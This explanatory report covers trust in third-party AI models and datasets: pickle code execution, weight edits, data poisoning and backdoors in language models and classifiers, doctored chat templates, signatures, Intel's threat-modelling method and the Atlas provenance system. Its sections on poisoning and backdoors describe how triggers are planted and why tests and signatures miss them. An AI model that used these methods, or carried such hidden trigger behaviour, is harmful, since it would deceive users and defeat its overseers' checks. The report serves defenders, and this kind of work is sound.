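# Justifying trust in third-party AI models and datasets through provenance, producer reputation and adoption history

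## Why third-party models and datasets are hard to trust

An AI system's supply chain is all the data, software and computers used to make and deliver a model, and the people who handle them. Few organisations control their whole supply chain. A company that wants a chatbot or an image classifier usually starts from a model that another organisation trained, often on data that neither of them collected, and it cannot inspect the computers used for the training. In this field, an *asset* is any model, dataset or other component of an AI system that needs protection. A *consumed asset* comes from outside the defender's infrastructure, and its *producer* is the person or organisation that made and released it. Organisations get many consumed assets from a *hub*, a service that stores and distributes models and datasets. Hugging Face runs the largest hub for open models.

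The defender of a finished product must decide what an adversary could have done to a third-party model or dataset before it arrived. Assuming the worst every time would rule out nearly all third-party models, but a defender needs grounds to assume less. A *security assumption* is a limit on the adversary that the defender states and justifies.

### The parts of a model

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how much each feature of an input affects the output. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), an account of Google's practice, describes training as adjusting those numbers until the model's answers come close to the example answers in its training data. A programmer can infer what a script does by reading it, but nobody can infer a model's behaviour by reading its weights. *The Grand Software Supply Chain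 of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) traces several problems that did not arise in ordinary software security to this difference.

A model's weights need a structure to hold them. The configuration lists that structure's attributes, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that loading code reads this list and builds the structure, which holds random numbers until the program copies the trained weights into it. The code normally comes from a standard library, but some producers ship their own with the weights. To run a producer's code, the user must turn on an option called trust_remote_code, which is off by default. Hugging Face says to turn it on only for repositories that the user trusts and whose code the user has read.

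Models that hold conversations also need a chat template. A language model only continues a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), so the template turns the conversation into a single sequence, with markers showing who is speaking. Two models built from the same base can expect different markers, and Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns of drastically worse performance with the wrong ones. The template is a small program that runs at every exchange, although it looks like formatting. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) centres on this point.

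A dataset is a collection of examples (text, images, medical records), sometimes with labels that give the right answer for each. Datasets have weaker version control than code. Cleaning, copying or extending a dataset can change its contents without changing its version number.

Developers use third-party models and datasets mainly to save time and money. Training a large model from scratch takes a great deal of both, while adapting an existing one takes comparatively little. For example, a developer can take a general image-recognition model and train it further on a much smaller set of diagnostic scans to get a model that flags abnormal X-rays. The X-ray model then inherits any flaws in the general one. Software adds more dependencies. Cesarano and Monperrus built a reference system from 48 open-source projects and counted 11,508 packages that those projects relied on directly or indirectly.

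### From the web to the user's machine

Suppose a laboratory trains a general language model, and a small software firm ends up running it inside a customer-service product.

The laboratory first collects text, mostly from the public web. Anyone who can publish a web page or who works for a company that sells data can try to get material into the collection. People then label and filter the text. A labeller could mislabel examples on purpose, and a bug in a filtering program could do similar damage without anyone intending it.

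Training comes next, and it runs for a long time on large clusters of machines. Employees with access could interfere with it, as could someone who breaks into the training platform or plants a flaw in the training software. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that training is harder to lock down than an ordinary software build because engineers often take ad hoc steps that no central script records, and many training libraries let them add new data or code during a run.

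After training, one person may save a model's weights to a file and another may upload it. Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish the trainer, who started the job that produced the model, from the publisher, whose account put it on the hub. They consider the case where the trainer has reason to distrust both the publisher and the laboratory's internal storage. Someone who steals the publisher's password could replace the file, as could the hub operator's staff or an intruder on the hub. A stranger could also upload a different model under a similar name.

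Our software firm may never use the laboratory's own file. Producers tend to release full-precision weights, which need expensive hardware, so volunteers convert them into smaller versions that ordinary machines can run. GGUF, a popular format for these versions, packs the weights, settings and chat template into a single file. Each volunteer is another person who could have changed something, and Fogel and colleagues observe that nothing on the hub verifies that the bundled parts still match the originals.

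The last stage is the firm's own computer, where other people's software opens the file. Cesarano and Monperrus recount how, early in 2026, attackers compromised a component in the release process of LiteLLM, a library for connecting applications to language models. The attackers then published a version that stole cloud credentials from the machines that installed it, however carefully a firm had chosen its model.

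### Malicious code, altered weights and poisoned data

Interference along this route can do three rather different kinds of harm.

*Loading-time code execution* is an attack in which opening a model's files runs the attacker's program, regardless of what the weights do. It usually uses pickle, a Python file format. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the computer carries out to rebuild the saved object, and those instructions can run arbitrary code. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this with a harmless file containing one line of text. With an extra instruction inserted, opening the file prints a taunt and then returns the original text intact. In February 2024, researchers disclosed that about a hundred models on Hugging Face carried malicious code of this sort. Safer formats that store only weights exist, but Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner*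 (2025) describes pickle use by major machine-learning frameworks as pervasive.

The second harm is a change to the weights themselves. In one demonstration that Chaudhuri and colleagues cite, researchers edited a popular model to spread misinformation and uploaded it under a legitimate-looking name. A malware scanner would not detect this because it searches for code, and the edit changes only a few of the numbers in the file. Comparing the file with the producer's original would expose the edit at once.

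That comparison cannot detect *data poisoning*, which means placing chosen examples in training data to change what the model learns. The producer's original is already poisoned, so an exact copy still matches it. Attackers often use poisoning to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger they chose.

An attacker may need only a few hundred documents to poison a large language model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. One hundred such documents did not work, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. The largest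 model had read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up only 0.00016% of its training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an implausible amount of text.

Gibberish is a mild payload, and the 13-billion-weight model is small compared with current commercial ones. Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. It would be unwise to rely on this effect. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the web text in a model's first stage of training, then put the model through clean later stages of the kind developers use to build assistants. They found that a backdoor could survive,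 and that tests of the finished model's abilities on ordinary inputs did not reveal it.

Behavioural testing, even if improved enough to catch some backdoors, does not prevent the first harm, malicious code that runs when a model file is opened. A pickle file can send the user's passwords to an attacker as it opens and still load a model that answers every test question correctly.

A doctored chat template does not fit neatly under any of the three headings. It can add hidden instructions to a conversation without changing the producer's weights, so a defender who compares only the weights will miss it. Comparing every file in the package with the producer's release catches it, but only if the producer released a package in that form. Volunteers' conversions often have no original to compare against.

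### Hashes, signatures, attestations and logs

Comparing two files of several hundred gigabytes byte by byte is impractical, and the user does not have the producer's copy anyway. A *hash* solves both problems. It is a short value computed from a file by a fixed public procedure, and it changes if any part of the file changes. SHA-256, a common procedure, yields 64 characters however large the file is. Here are two five-letter files that differ in one capital:

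| Contents of the file | First 16 characters of its SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e |
| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25 |

The second value bears no resemblance to the first, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that yields a given SHA-256 hash. So a producer can publish the hash of a model, and a user can recompute it after the download. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) describes an early case from a public collection of image-recognition models. One model's hash did not match the value its authors had given, which suggested tampering, and another 22 models had no published hash. A mismatch can also occur because a producer updated a file and forgot to update the hash, so it is a reason to investigate rather than proof of tampering. Hashes also allow *pinning*, in which a developer fixes the exact version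 of an asset, by hash or revision number, so that later changes do not slip in. Pinning does not help if the chosen version was already bad.

A hash on a web page is only as trustworthy as the page, because an intruder who can replace the model can probably replace the hash too. A *signature* is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a given key or identity approved exactly these bytes. The producer makes it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An intruder who controls the page but lacks the secret key cannot forge it. Hugging Face lets uploaders sign their files, but Chaudhuri and colleagues reported in 2024 that few did, probably because managing keys is tedious.

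An *attestation* is a signed statement about how an asset was produced or on what machine a program ran. For example, it might record that a particular account trained a model on a given date, with the model and its training dataset identified by their hashes. For ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes check such a claim by rebuilding the program from its source and comparing hashes. This check cannot be used for model weights because repeating the training does not reproduce them bit for bit. A matching hash shows that the user has the model named in the attestation, but not that the model was produced as described.

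Someone who steals a producer's signing key can sign files in the producer's name. A *transparency log* is a public, append-only record in which later changes to an entry can be detected. If users accept only signatures that appear in the log, a thief has to leave an entry there, where the real producer can find it. This exposes the theft only if someone monitors the log. Sigstore, a free signing service that Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend for open models, keeps public transparency logs and issues keys that expire shortly after use, so there are fewer valid keys to steal.

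### Attacked producers and dishonest ones

These tools protect an honest producer's work from tampering by others, but how well they work depends on when the tampering happens. If an intruder swaps the file after the producer signs it, the signature no longer matches. But if the intruder corrupted the training data months earlier, the producer unknowingly signs a damaged model and every check passes. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance issued by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre with agencies from seven other nations, states that hashes and signatures verify data against its source and do not cover changes made before publication.

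A malicious producer is a separate problem, and Siva Kumar and colleagues listed it as one in 2019, giving the example of a firm that hires a contractor to train its model. Researchers had already built what a malicious contractor might deliver, a classifier for American road signs that generally worked well and read a stop sign as a speed limit only when the sign had a special sticker on it. If the contractor had signed that model, the signature would have been genuine. It would have identified the culprit, which is useful afterwards, but it would not have protected the customer.

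The two cases also differ in how much the adversary can do. Someone who posts poisoned web pages can *Contribute* to a dataset, meaning add to it without reading the rest, and can *Influence* the model only through what it learns. A dishonest producer can *Make Arbitrary Changes*, altering any part of the asset in any way. A defender who worries only about outsiders may reasonably trust a producer's own records, but those records are much weaker evidence when the producer is a suspect, unless someone else can confirm them.

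### Provenance, reputation and adoption

Three kinds of evidence can support a security assumption that falls short of the worst case.

A *provenance record* shows where an asset came from and what was done to it, ideally with hashes and signatures at each step so that nobody can alter the record undetected. Good records can rule out some kinds of interference, such as someone swapping the asset between the laboratory and the hub. They can also show that a model was trained on a particular dataset, but that doesn't establish that the dataset was clean.

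A producer's reputation is some reason for trust, because an established laboratory has more to lose from sabotaging its customers than an anonymous account does, and it probably secures its machines better. Official opinion is not fully settled on how much weight reputation should carry. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners call using reputable providers a simple and effective way to reduce risk, but they also tell readers to treat everything from the web as untrusted. Chaudhuri and colleagues are stricter, and advise developers who take models from another organisation to regard the publisher as untrusted. This advice is compatible if a good reputation is treated as a reason to expect fewer problems, but not as proof that there are none. Reputation also provides no assurance if the file did not come from the producer it names.

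Adoption history concerns who has examined or used the asset since its release. Fogel and colleagues note that users already treat high download counts as an informal sign of safety. But a download count measures use, and most users inspect very little. Years of wide use would probably expose a file that installs malware on every machine that opens it. They are unlikely to expose a backdoor, because ordinary users never type the trigger. Experiments are needed to determine whether specialists who look for a backdoor can find it.

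## Intel's method for stating what an adversary could have done

A defender who relies on a producer's records or reputation has to say exactly what that evidence rules out. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) of Intel propose a vocabulary and a procedure for this. They wrote for security teams that know how to protect ordinary software but may know little about attacks on AI. Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, how they could do it and what damage would follow.

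Most threat modelling for AI starts from a known attack. A team might take one from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, split it into steps and search its product for a weakness that would permit each step. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call this approach top-down and see two drawbacks. The team has to search the product again for every new attack, and it has to see inside every system that helped to make the product. An organisation that adopts someone else's model rarely has that access. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues instead propose listing once what an adversary could do to each asset, then comparing any number of attacks with the list.

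### Eight types of asset and nine capabilities

Security analysts usually describe a weakness by whether it would let an adversary read an asset (confidentiality), change it (integrity) or block access to it (availability). Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also grade how much an adversary could read or change, because some attacks on AI need only slight access.

Their eight types of asset are:

- datasets
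- model parameters, which include the weights
- hyperparameters, settings such as a model's architecture or how fast it learns
- inputs
- outputs
- details that come with an output, such as a confidence score
- the criteria that a model or dataset must meet in testing or monitoring
- the results of that testing or monitoring

Test results need protection because they show an adversary where the model is weak and because a false result could lead developers to alter a dataset. The scheme has no separate type for the code that opens a model file, so a pickle file that runs an attacker's program counts as an ordinary software weakness. The analyst has to work out which assets that program could reach.

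The nine capabilities run from strongest to weakest:

| Capability | What the adversary can do | What it also gives them over the same asset |
|---|---|---|
| Make Arbitrary Changes | Alter any part without constraint | Every capability below except Monitor (they can withhold the asset by deleting it) |
| Inspect | Read the asset | Partially Inspect, Indirectly Inspect |
| Make Limited Changes | Alter only part, or only in constrained ways | Partially Inspect, Influence, Indirectly Inspect, Contribute |
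| Partially Inspect | Read part of the asset | Indirectly Inspect |
| Influence | Affect the asset through something related to it | Indirectly Inspect |
| Indirectly Inspect | Learn about the asset from side effects, such as its outputs | Nothing further |
| Contribute | Add data without reading the rest | Influence and Indirectly Inspect, through their own data only |
| Withhold | Prevent others from using the asset | Nothing further |
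| Monitor | The weakest form of sight in the ranking | Nothing further |

A defender's claims must be consistent with the right-hand column. For example, someone who can Make Limited Changes to a dataset can also Contribute to it, so a defender who rules out Contribute must also rule out Make Limited Changes. These implications apply only to the capabilities an adversary has. When describing an attack, an analyst lists the least access it requires, and any stronger capability over the same asset would also be enough.

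An adversary can also use a weak capability to gain a strong one. For example, someone who times a model's responses can only Indirectly Inspect its architecture. But if run times differ noticeably between architectures, the timings may reveal which one the model uses, and the adversary can then Inspect the architecture.

### How capabilities weaken along the way

An adversary rarely has the same power over a whole asset as over the part they control. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of a dataset with two sources, one controlled by the adversary and one trusted by the developers. The people labelling the data would notice anything blatant, so the adversary can only Make Limited Changes to their own source. The adversary cannot see the trusted source at all, but can Contribute to the combined dataset.

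The same reasoning applies to prompts. A language model that can call other programs reads a description of each program along with the user's question. An adversary who writes one of those descriptions fully controls it but cannot see the question, so they can Contribute to the complete prompt. The doctored chat templates that Fogel and colleagues studied give an adversary at least that much power over every conversation.

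Capabilities weaken again between a dataset and the model trained on it. An adversary who can Contribute to the training data can only Influence the model, because they cannot set a particular weight to a particular value. Conversely, a user who studies a model's answers can Indirectly Inspect its training data, because models memorise some of the data they are trained on.

Contribute is a weak capability, but it can still do serious harm. Intel's paper calls it "uniquely prevalent, and devastating, for AI", and Souly and colleagues' experiment, in which 250 documents were enough for the attack to succeed, supports that description.

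The rules for weakening are less exact than they appear in the table. In Intel's account of how developers assemble a dataset, full control over some of the raw data becomes Make Limited Changes over the dataset. However, full control over a program's description becomes only Contribute over the prompt. Both definitions fit someone who controls one part of an asset and cannot read the rest, so two careful analysts could record different capabilities for the same situation. The difference doesn't matter for an attack that needs only Contribute, since either capability is enough. But the analysts would disagree about whether an attack that needs Make Limited Changes is possible.

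### From capabilities to attacks

The procedure has three steps:

1. The team goes through each stage of the work inside its own product, lists the assets there, and records which capability each known weakness would give an adversary. A hardware specialist who finds that a fault in a chip can alter weights while the model runs only has to record that fact. They do not need to know which attacks on AI it would permit.
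2. For every consumed asset, the team writes down what an adversary could have done to it before it arrived, and why the team assumes no more than that. These assumptions go into the same list as the weaknesses from step 1. The authors call the combined list the adversary's footprint.
3. The team compares the footprint with a collection of attacks. Each attack has a set of requirements, and each requirement names an asset and the least capability needed over it.

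An attack is in scope if the footprint contains at least one match for each of its requirements. Otherwise, the team marks it out of scope and records the unmet requirement. When researchers publish a new attack, the team only has to list its requirements and compare them with the existing footprint.

An attack could count as in scope even though no single adversary can carry it out. For example, it might require altering both the training data, which only the hub's staff could do, and the inputs, which only customers could do. Where this matters, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest keeping a separate record of what each kind of adversary could do. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) already provides a version of this record, listing four types of adversary and the assets each can reach.

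### What the paper accepts as justification

The second step determines how far a defender may trust a third-party model, and it is the least detailed. The algorithm's instructions are to "consider producer reputation, provenance information, and asset properties", document the reasons for trust or distrust, and return a list of capabilities. The paper explains this in one paragraph.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue that defenders can justify assuming an adversary had less than full control over an outside asset. On the pessimistic view, taking in any such asset is a massive risk, since the defender can't guarantee that nobody gained full control over it. Defenders could justify a weaker assumption with provenance information, which should cover the asset's whole life from creation to deployment. One example is Atlas, a system co-written by Spoczynski that records each step of a model's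 making. Defenders might also trust a large AI corporation's infrastructure more than that of an anonymous account on a public repository. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also consider it easier to justify trust in a pre-trained model's validation if many people have adopted the model and both academic and industry researchers have studied it.

These claims are narrow. The paper connects reputation to how well the producer's infrastructure keeps intruders out. It does not claim that a large company is honest, or that the web pages it collected were clean. It connects adoption to validation, which is how well people have checked the model's behaviour. It gives no data for either claim and hedges both with "could" and "might".

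Intel's procedure is still an improvement on a checklist, because it requires a firm to name the capability that each precaution removes. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists the usual precautions for pre-trained models: checksums or signatures, reputable platforms, audits, scans for backdoors and tests in isolation. A firm could take all of them without knowing which attacks it had ruled out.

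### A pre-trained image classifier

The paper's main example of an attack is a backdoor in an image classifier that blocks online ads promoting racism or political extremism. The adversary wants the classifier to pass a forbidden ad whenever the image contains a trigger, which could be a pattern of visual noise too faint for people to see.

The attack works only if some of the training images labeled "benign" contain the trigger and the adversary can put the trigger on the ads they later submit. An adversary who cannot buy advertising space, for example, cannot use the backdoor.

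Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe four ways to get the trigger into the training data:

- The adversary adds it to images in a public dataset that the victim then uses. This takes Make Limited Changes, because the alterations must be hard to see.
- They break into the victim's systems and alter images during collection or in storage, which also takes Make Limited Changes.
- They compromise a data augmentation library, which is software that crops, rotates or otherwise varies images just before the model learns from them. Developers seldom save or review these temporary copies, so the adversary can Make Arbitrary Changes.
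- They make harmless-looking images that contain the trigger and get them into the stream of new training data. This takes only Contribute.

The attack therefore requires Contribute over the training data and Make Limited Changes over the inputs.

Suppose a firm that sells advertising space takes in a classifier of this kind from an established laboratory. The laboratory has published a signed statement with the hash of the weights, and the firm's copy matches. The weights are in a format that cannot run code. The laboratory collected its training images from the open web. The firm considers the laboratory honest and its machines secure, and writes down the following:

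| Asset | Worst case | Evidence | What the firm assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Make Arbitrary Changes | The hash matches the signed statement | Nobody has changed them since the signing |
| Training data | Make Arbitrary Changes | The laboratory has secure machines, but its images came from the open web | Anyone who publishes images can Contribute |
| Inputs | Make Arbitrary Changes | Customers design their own ads | Customers can Make Arbitrary Changes to their ads |

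The matching hash rules out an adversary who planted a backdoor by editing the weights after the signing, which would not have required touching the training data. But it does not rule out the attack described above. That attack requires Contribute over the training data, which the firm has left on its list, and Make Limited Changes over an ad, which full control over the ad includes. Both requirements are met, so the attack is in scope. The laboratory may have signed a model that already contained the backdoor.

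This example also shows that the collection of attacks must be complete. The paper's backdoor entry mentions training data and inputs, but not weights. If an adversary could rewrite the weights but not access the training data, a literal comparison would put that entry out of scope, even though the adversary could easily plant a backdoor. The paper does list direct changes to a model as a way to control its outputs, so the collection needs a second entry for that route.

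To prevent the attack, the firm would have to eliminate one of the two requirements. On the training side, it could choose a classifier whose producer can show that every image came from a source closed to outsiders. That removes the Contribute capability for outsiders, but the firm must also rule out the stronger capabilities, which also satisfy the requirement. Hashing the dataset at collection and checking the hash before training would reveal changes in storage. It would not reveal a compromised augmentation library, which alters images on their way into the model without changing the stored files. The producer's record therefore has to cover the training software too.

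This firm would find it harder to argue that an adversary can't supply inputs to the model, because its business is accepting images from strangers. A factory that uses a classifier only on photographs of its own products, taken by its own cameras, might be able to argue this.

The firm could instead train its own classifier from scratch on images it has vetted, but this would be expensive. Training the existing one further is cheaper but less certain to remove the backdoor, since backdoors could survive later stages of clean training in Hu and colleagues' experiments on language models. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also suggest leaving the backdoor in place and comparing the classifier's answer with that of a second model, or with information from a non-AI source. The attack then remains in scope but is less likely to succeed. The second model should be trained on different data, because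 one trained on the same web images could share the backdoor.

Given its evidence, the firm can assume that no adversary has changed the weights since the laboratory signed them. It must also assume that strangers could Contribute to the training data and, through it, Influence the model. If the firm doubted the laboratory's honesty, it would again have to assume that an adversary could Make Arbitrary Changes to both the data and the weights, because the laboratory itself produced the signed statement.

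### Why work at the boundary

Intel's main argument for the method is that it does not require access to the producer's systems. A defender only has to state what someone could have done to the model before it reached the defender's systems, without finding individual weaknesses in the laboratory's training cluster. For closed models, this is often the only kind of analysis an outsider can do.

Producers could use the same terms. A laboratory might guarantee that nobody outside the company could Contribute to its fine-tuning data, and a customer could copy that line into its own footprint. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues extend the idea to makers of processors and cloud services, which could state what protection their products give to the models that run on them. The laboratory would have to publish something about its security but would not have to open its systems. *Publish Your Threat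 Models! The benefits far outweigh the dangers* (2025) argues for such publication in general. Like a producer's own records, such a guarantee gives little assurance to a customer who suspects the producer.

The method also saves work because a team can reuse its footprint for every new attack. The same assumptions about a model can also apply to two products that contain it, because those assumptions depend on how the producer made the model, not on how the customer uses it. The team still has to check that the reasons hold, but this is less work than repeating the analysis.

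Intel recommends combining its method with attack catalogues where a team can see enough of the system to do both. In its guidance on threat modelling for AI applications, Microsoft asks teams to do something similar to the method's second step by recording which external data sources a system takes in and under what trust assumptions.

### Earlier and rival methods

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues present Intel's method as the first bottom-up approach to threat modelling for AI. That claim is too strong, or at least depends on a narrow meaning of bottom-up. In *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022), Mauri and Damiani had already proposed an asset-centred method that derives threats from the ways each type of asset can fail. In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024), von der Assen and colleagues built ThreatFinderAI, a tool that helps users list assets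 and threats and estimates the risk that remains after countermeasures. They tested it by asking participants to recreate a threat model that security experts had made for a healthcare platform. Intel's treatment of consumed assets seems to be newer. It gives a justified assumption about someone else's system the same form as a weakness in the team's own.

Earlier methods appear to be weak in this area. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, applied three of them, including ThreatFinderAI, to a small firm's system for reading customers' emails and writing market reports. They compared the results with a standard list of ten risks for language-model applications and found that the methods offered limited support for supply-chain risks. The study covered only one system at one firm. Intel's method was not among the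 candidates, since they searched the literature in June 2025, only a month after Intel's paper came out.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of Intel's method. The paper contains worked cases but does not measure whether teams using the method find more threats than other teams do. In the case of a system that answers questions from a company's documents, the authors mostly describe capabilities as Read, Write and Execute and make little use of their own nine terms. Other teams may also struggle to use those terms consistently.

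Some practitioners object to starting from assets. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Assets, Again* cites a process that tells a team to identify and classify its network devices, servers and applications as an example of problems its author sees repeatedly. Such an inventory can take a lot of time before anyone asks what could go wrong. The objection is weaker for a firm assessing three downloaded models than for one listing everything it owns.

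A more serious limitation is that a capability is either on Intel's list or off it. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) criticise an earlier method for treating feasibility as yes or no, which hides differences of degree and makes it hard to set priorities. The same criticism applies to Intel's list. In their own method, an assessor inspects evidence such as version pinning, signatures and provenance attestations, and scores each safeguard from 0 to 3 against fixed written criteria. A program then combines these scores to rate the feasibility of each attack technique in MITRE ATLAS, also from 0 to 3. They proved that raising a safeguard's score never raises a technique's feasibility rating.

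Huang and colleagues raised a chosen set of safeguards to the top score for five open-source AI projects and ran the program again. For KServe, software for running models as a service, the number of techniques in the lowest feasibility band rose from two to nine. The worst technique's rating did not improve, because it depended on safeguards outside the chosen set. These results show that the ratings respond to the scores, but not that real attacks became harder by the same amount. Huang and colleagues say that their levels are not probabilities. The method also requires evidence that an assessor can inspect, which a closed producer may not provide.

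*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) is more quantitative, and treats a safeguard as something that reduces how often a loss occurs or how large it is. For backdoors in third-party models, a defender would probably have to guess both figures.

### Evidence that is cheap to fake

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues do not explain how far each kind of evidence should lower an assumption. Evidence should lower it only if that evidence is more common among sound models than among compromised ones. How far depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the model is sound, divided by the chance of seeing it if the model is compromised. Dividing the odds of compromise by this ratio gives the new odds, but probability theory does not supply the ratio's value.

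Every number in the following example is invented. Imagine 100,000 models on a hub, of which 1,000 are compromised and 99,000 are sound. A defender who picks one at random has a 1% chance of picking a compromised one. Now suppose the defender considers only models with a certain kind of evidence:

| Evidence and type of compromise (all numbers invented) | Compromised models that have it | Sound models that have it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of compromise given the evidence |
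|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's page claims that its training data is clean (any compromise) | 900 of 1,000 | 89,100 of 99,000 | 1 | 1% |
| A valid signature from the producer (someone swapped the file after release) | 1 of 1,000 | 9,900 of 99,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| A valid signature from the producer (someone poisoned the training data) | 100 of 1,000 | 9,900 of 99,000 | 1 | 1% |
| A high download count (an uploader can inflate it) | 100 of 1,000 | 19,800 of 99,000 | 2 | 0.5% |

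The claim on the model's page is worthless as evidence because anyone can type it, and this would be true even if every trustworthy producer made it. A signature is strong evidence against a swapped file but no evidence against poisoned training data, because the producer may have unknowingly signed a poisoned model. The value of a signature, or of any other evidence, therefore depends on which kind of compromise the defender is considering.

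When few producers sign their files, a missing signature is only weak evidence that a file was swapped. In the example, it raises the probability of a swap from 1% to about 1.1%.

These ratios can also change. If defenders start to rely on download counts, attackers have more reason to inflate them, and the ratio falls towards 1. Evidence keeps its value longer when an attacker would need something hard to get in order to fake it, such as a secret key or the agreement of an independent examiner.

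A defender can correctly multiply the ratios for several pieces of evidence only if each piece adds information that the others do not contain. Many people download a model because a famous laboratory made it, so a defender who counts both the laboratory's fame and the downloads is partly counting the same fact twice. A provenance record and a statement of good practice from the same producer have a similar problem, because a dishonest producer could falsify both.

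The defender has to turn a probability into a yes-or-no entry on Intel's list, and that entry includes a decision about how much risk is acceptable. This complicates the claim that products can share assumptions. A firm that sorts holiday photographs might ignore a 0.5% chance that a model is compromised and strike out the capability, while a hospital that reads scans with the same model might keep it, even if they agree about the evidence. Two such teams can safely share the evidence and the kind of compromise it counts against, but each should decide for itself which capabilities to remove.

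## Atlas, a system that records each step of a model's making

Intel's threat-modelling paper gives Atlas as an example of the provenance information that could justify trusting an outside model. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) describe its design and a working prototype in *Atlas*. All three work at Intel Labs, and the prototype depends on a feature of Intel's processors, so Intel would gain if customers began to demand provenance records.

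Atlas is meant for producers who take data and models from hubs, rent computers from a cloud provider and pass the result on to customers. Any of these parties could be malicious, including the producer. Developers already use tools that log what went into a training run, but those logs are usually unsigned, so a customer cannot tell whether someone has edited them.

### Making a record

A program called the attestation client runs alongside each stage, from preparing the data to deploying the model. It hashes every input and output file.

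The stage runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a processor feature that isolates a program and lets outsiders check which program ran. The prototype uses Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which isolates a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory to keep the cloud provider's software from reading it. It also hashes the software that loads at startup and reports the hash, signing the report with a key that Intel vouches for. A customer who knows the hash of the correct training software can compare it with the reported hash, which could expose a compromised augmentation library like the one in Intel's ad-classifier example.

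When the stage ends, the client writes a record of the hashes, the hardware and the software, and signs it with a key generated inside the trusted execution environment. Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, which links the records into a chain.

Suppose a firm hires a contractor to turn a general text model into one that sorts customers' complaints by urgency. The contractor rents a cloud machine and produces four records:

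| Record | What goes in | What comes out | Earlier record it links to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: collection | Complaints from the firm's database | Raw file | None |
| B: cleaning | Raw file | Training dataset | A |
| C: fine-tuning | Training dataset and base model | Finished weights | B |
| D: evaluation | Finished weights and test questions | Scores | C |

Anyone who rewrites record A changes its hash, so it no longer matches the hash stored in B. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite B, C and D as well, and get a valid signature for each.

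In this example, the laboratory that trained the base model did not use Atlas, so the chain starts with the hash the laboratory published and has no record of how the base model was made.

Atlas writes its records in a format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose standard was first adopted to show where photographs and videos came from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* treats a fine-tuned model much as the example does, listing the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as its "ingredients". It also recommends that producers record the intermediate copies they save during training, so that users can trace two later versions back to a shared ancestor. For datasets, it suggests separate records for the training, test and evaluation portions. An attacker can do harm by changing how a producer divides the data or the order in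 which the model processes it.

### Storing records in a Merkle tree

A dishonest contractor could still throw away a whole chain and write a new one. To make this detectable, the client sends each record to a transparency log built as a *Merkle tree*, a structure that condenses any number of records into one hash. With the four records above, and H standing for the hash procedure, it works like this:

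1. The log hashes each record, which gives H(A), H(B), H(C) and H(D).
2. It joins the first two hashes and hashes the result to get AB. It does the same with the other two to get CD.
3. It joins AB and CD and hashes them to get a single value, the root.

A customer who has record C and the root needs only two more values, H(D) and AB, to check that C is in the log. They hash C, combine the result with H(D) to get CD, combine AB with CD, and compare the answer with the root. For a log of a million records, they would need about 20 values.

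If someone later alters C, then H(C), CD and the root all change. Adding a record also changes the root but leaves the old tree intact. When a fifth record E arrives, the log hashes the old root together with H(E) to get the new root. Anyone can then check that the new root was built from the old one, but only if they have a saved copy of the old root. A dishonest log operator could also show different trees to different customers.

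Atlas can also keep a separate tree for each pipeline and put the root of an earlier tree into a later one. The prototype extends Rekor, the transparency log from the Sigstore project.

### Three stages of verification

A verifier may be a customer, an auditor or a regulator. They first decide what they expect to find: which organisations did the work, with which software and in which order. Verification then has three stages:

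1. The verification service checks the signatures and compares each file's hash with its "golden value", the known good hash held in the log.
2. It checks the hardware's signed reports to confirm that the expected software ran on the expected kind of machine.
3. It follows the links between records as far back as the verifier's policy requires.

The attestation client also requests verification whenever a stage takes in a file, so a bad file should be caught before training begins. In the complaints example, the design leads to these results:

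| What happens | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|
| Someone swaps the dataset between cleaning and fine-tuning | The dataset's hash in C differs from the one in B, so stage 1 fails |
| The contractor runs different training software | The software hash in the hardware's report is wrong, so stage 2 fails |
| The contractor skips the cleaning | C links directly to A, so stage 3 fails if the policy requires cleaning |
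| The hub serves other weights | The downloaded file's hash differs from the one in C, so stage 1 fails |
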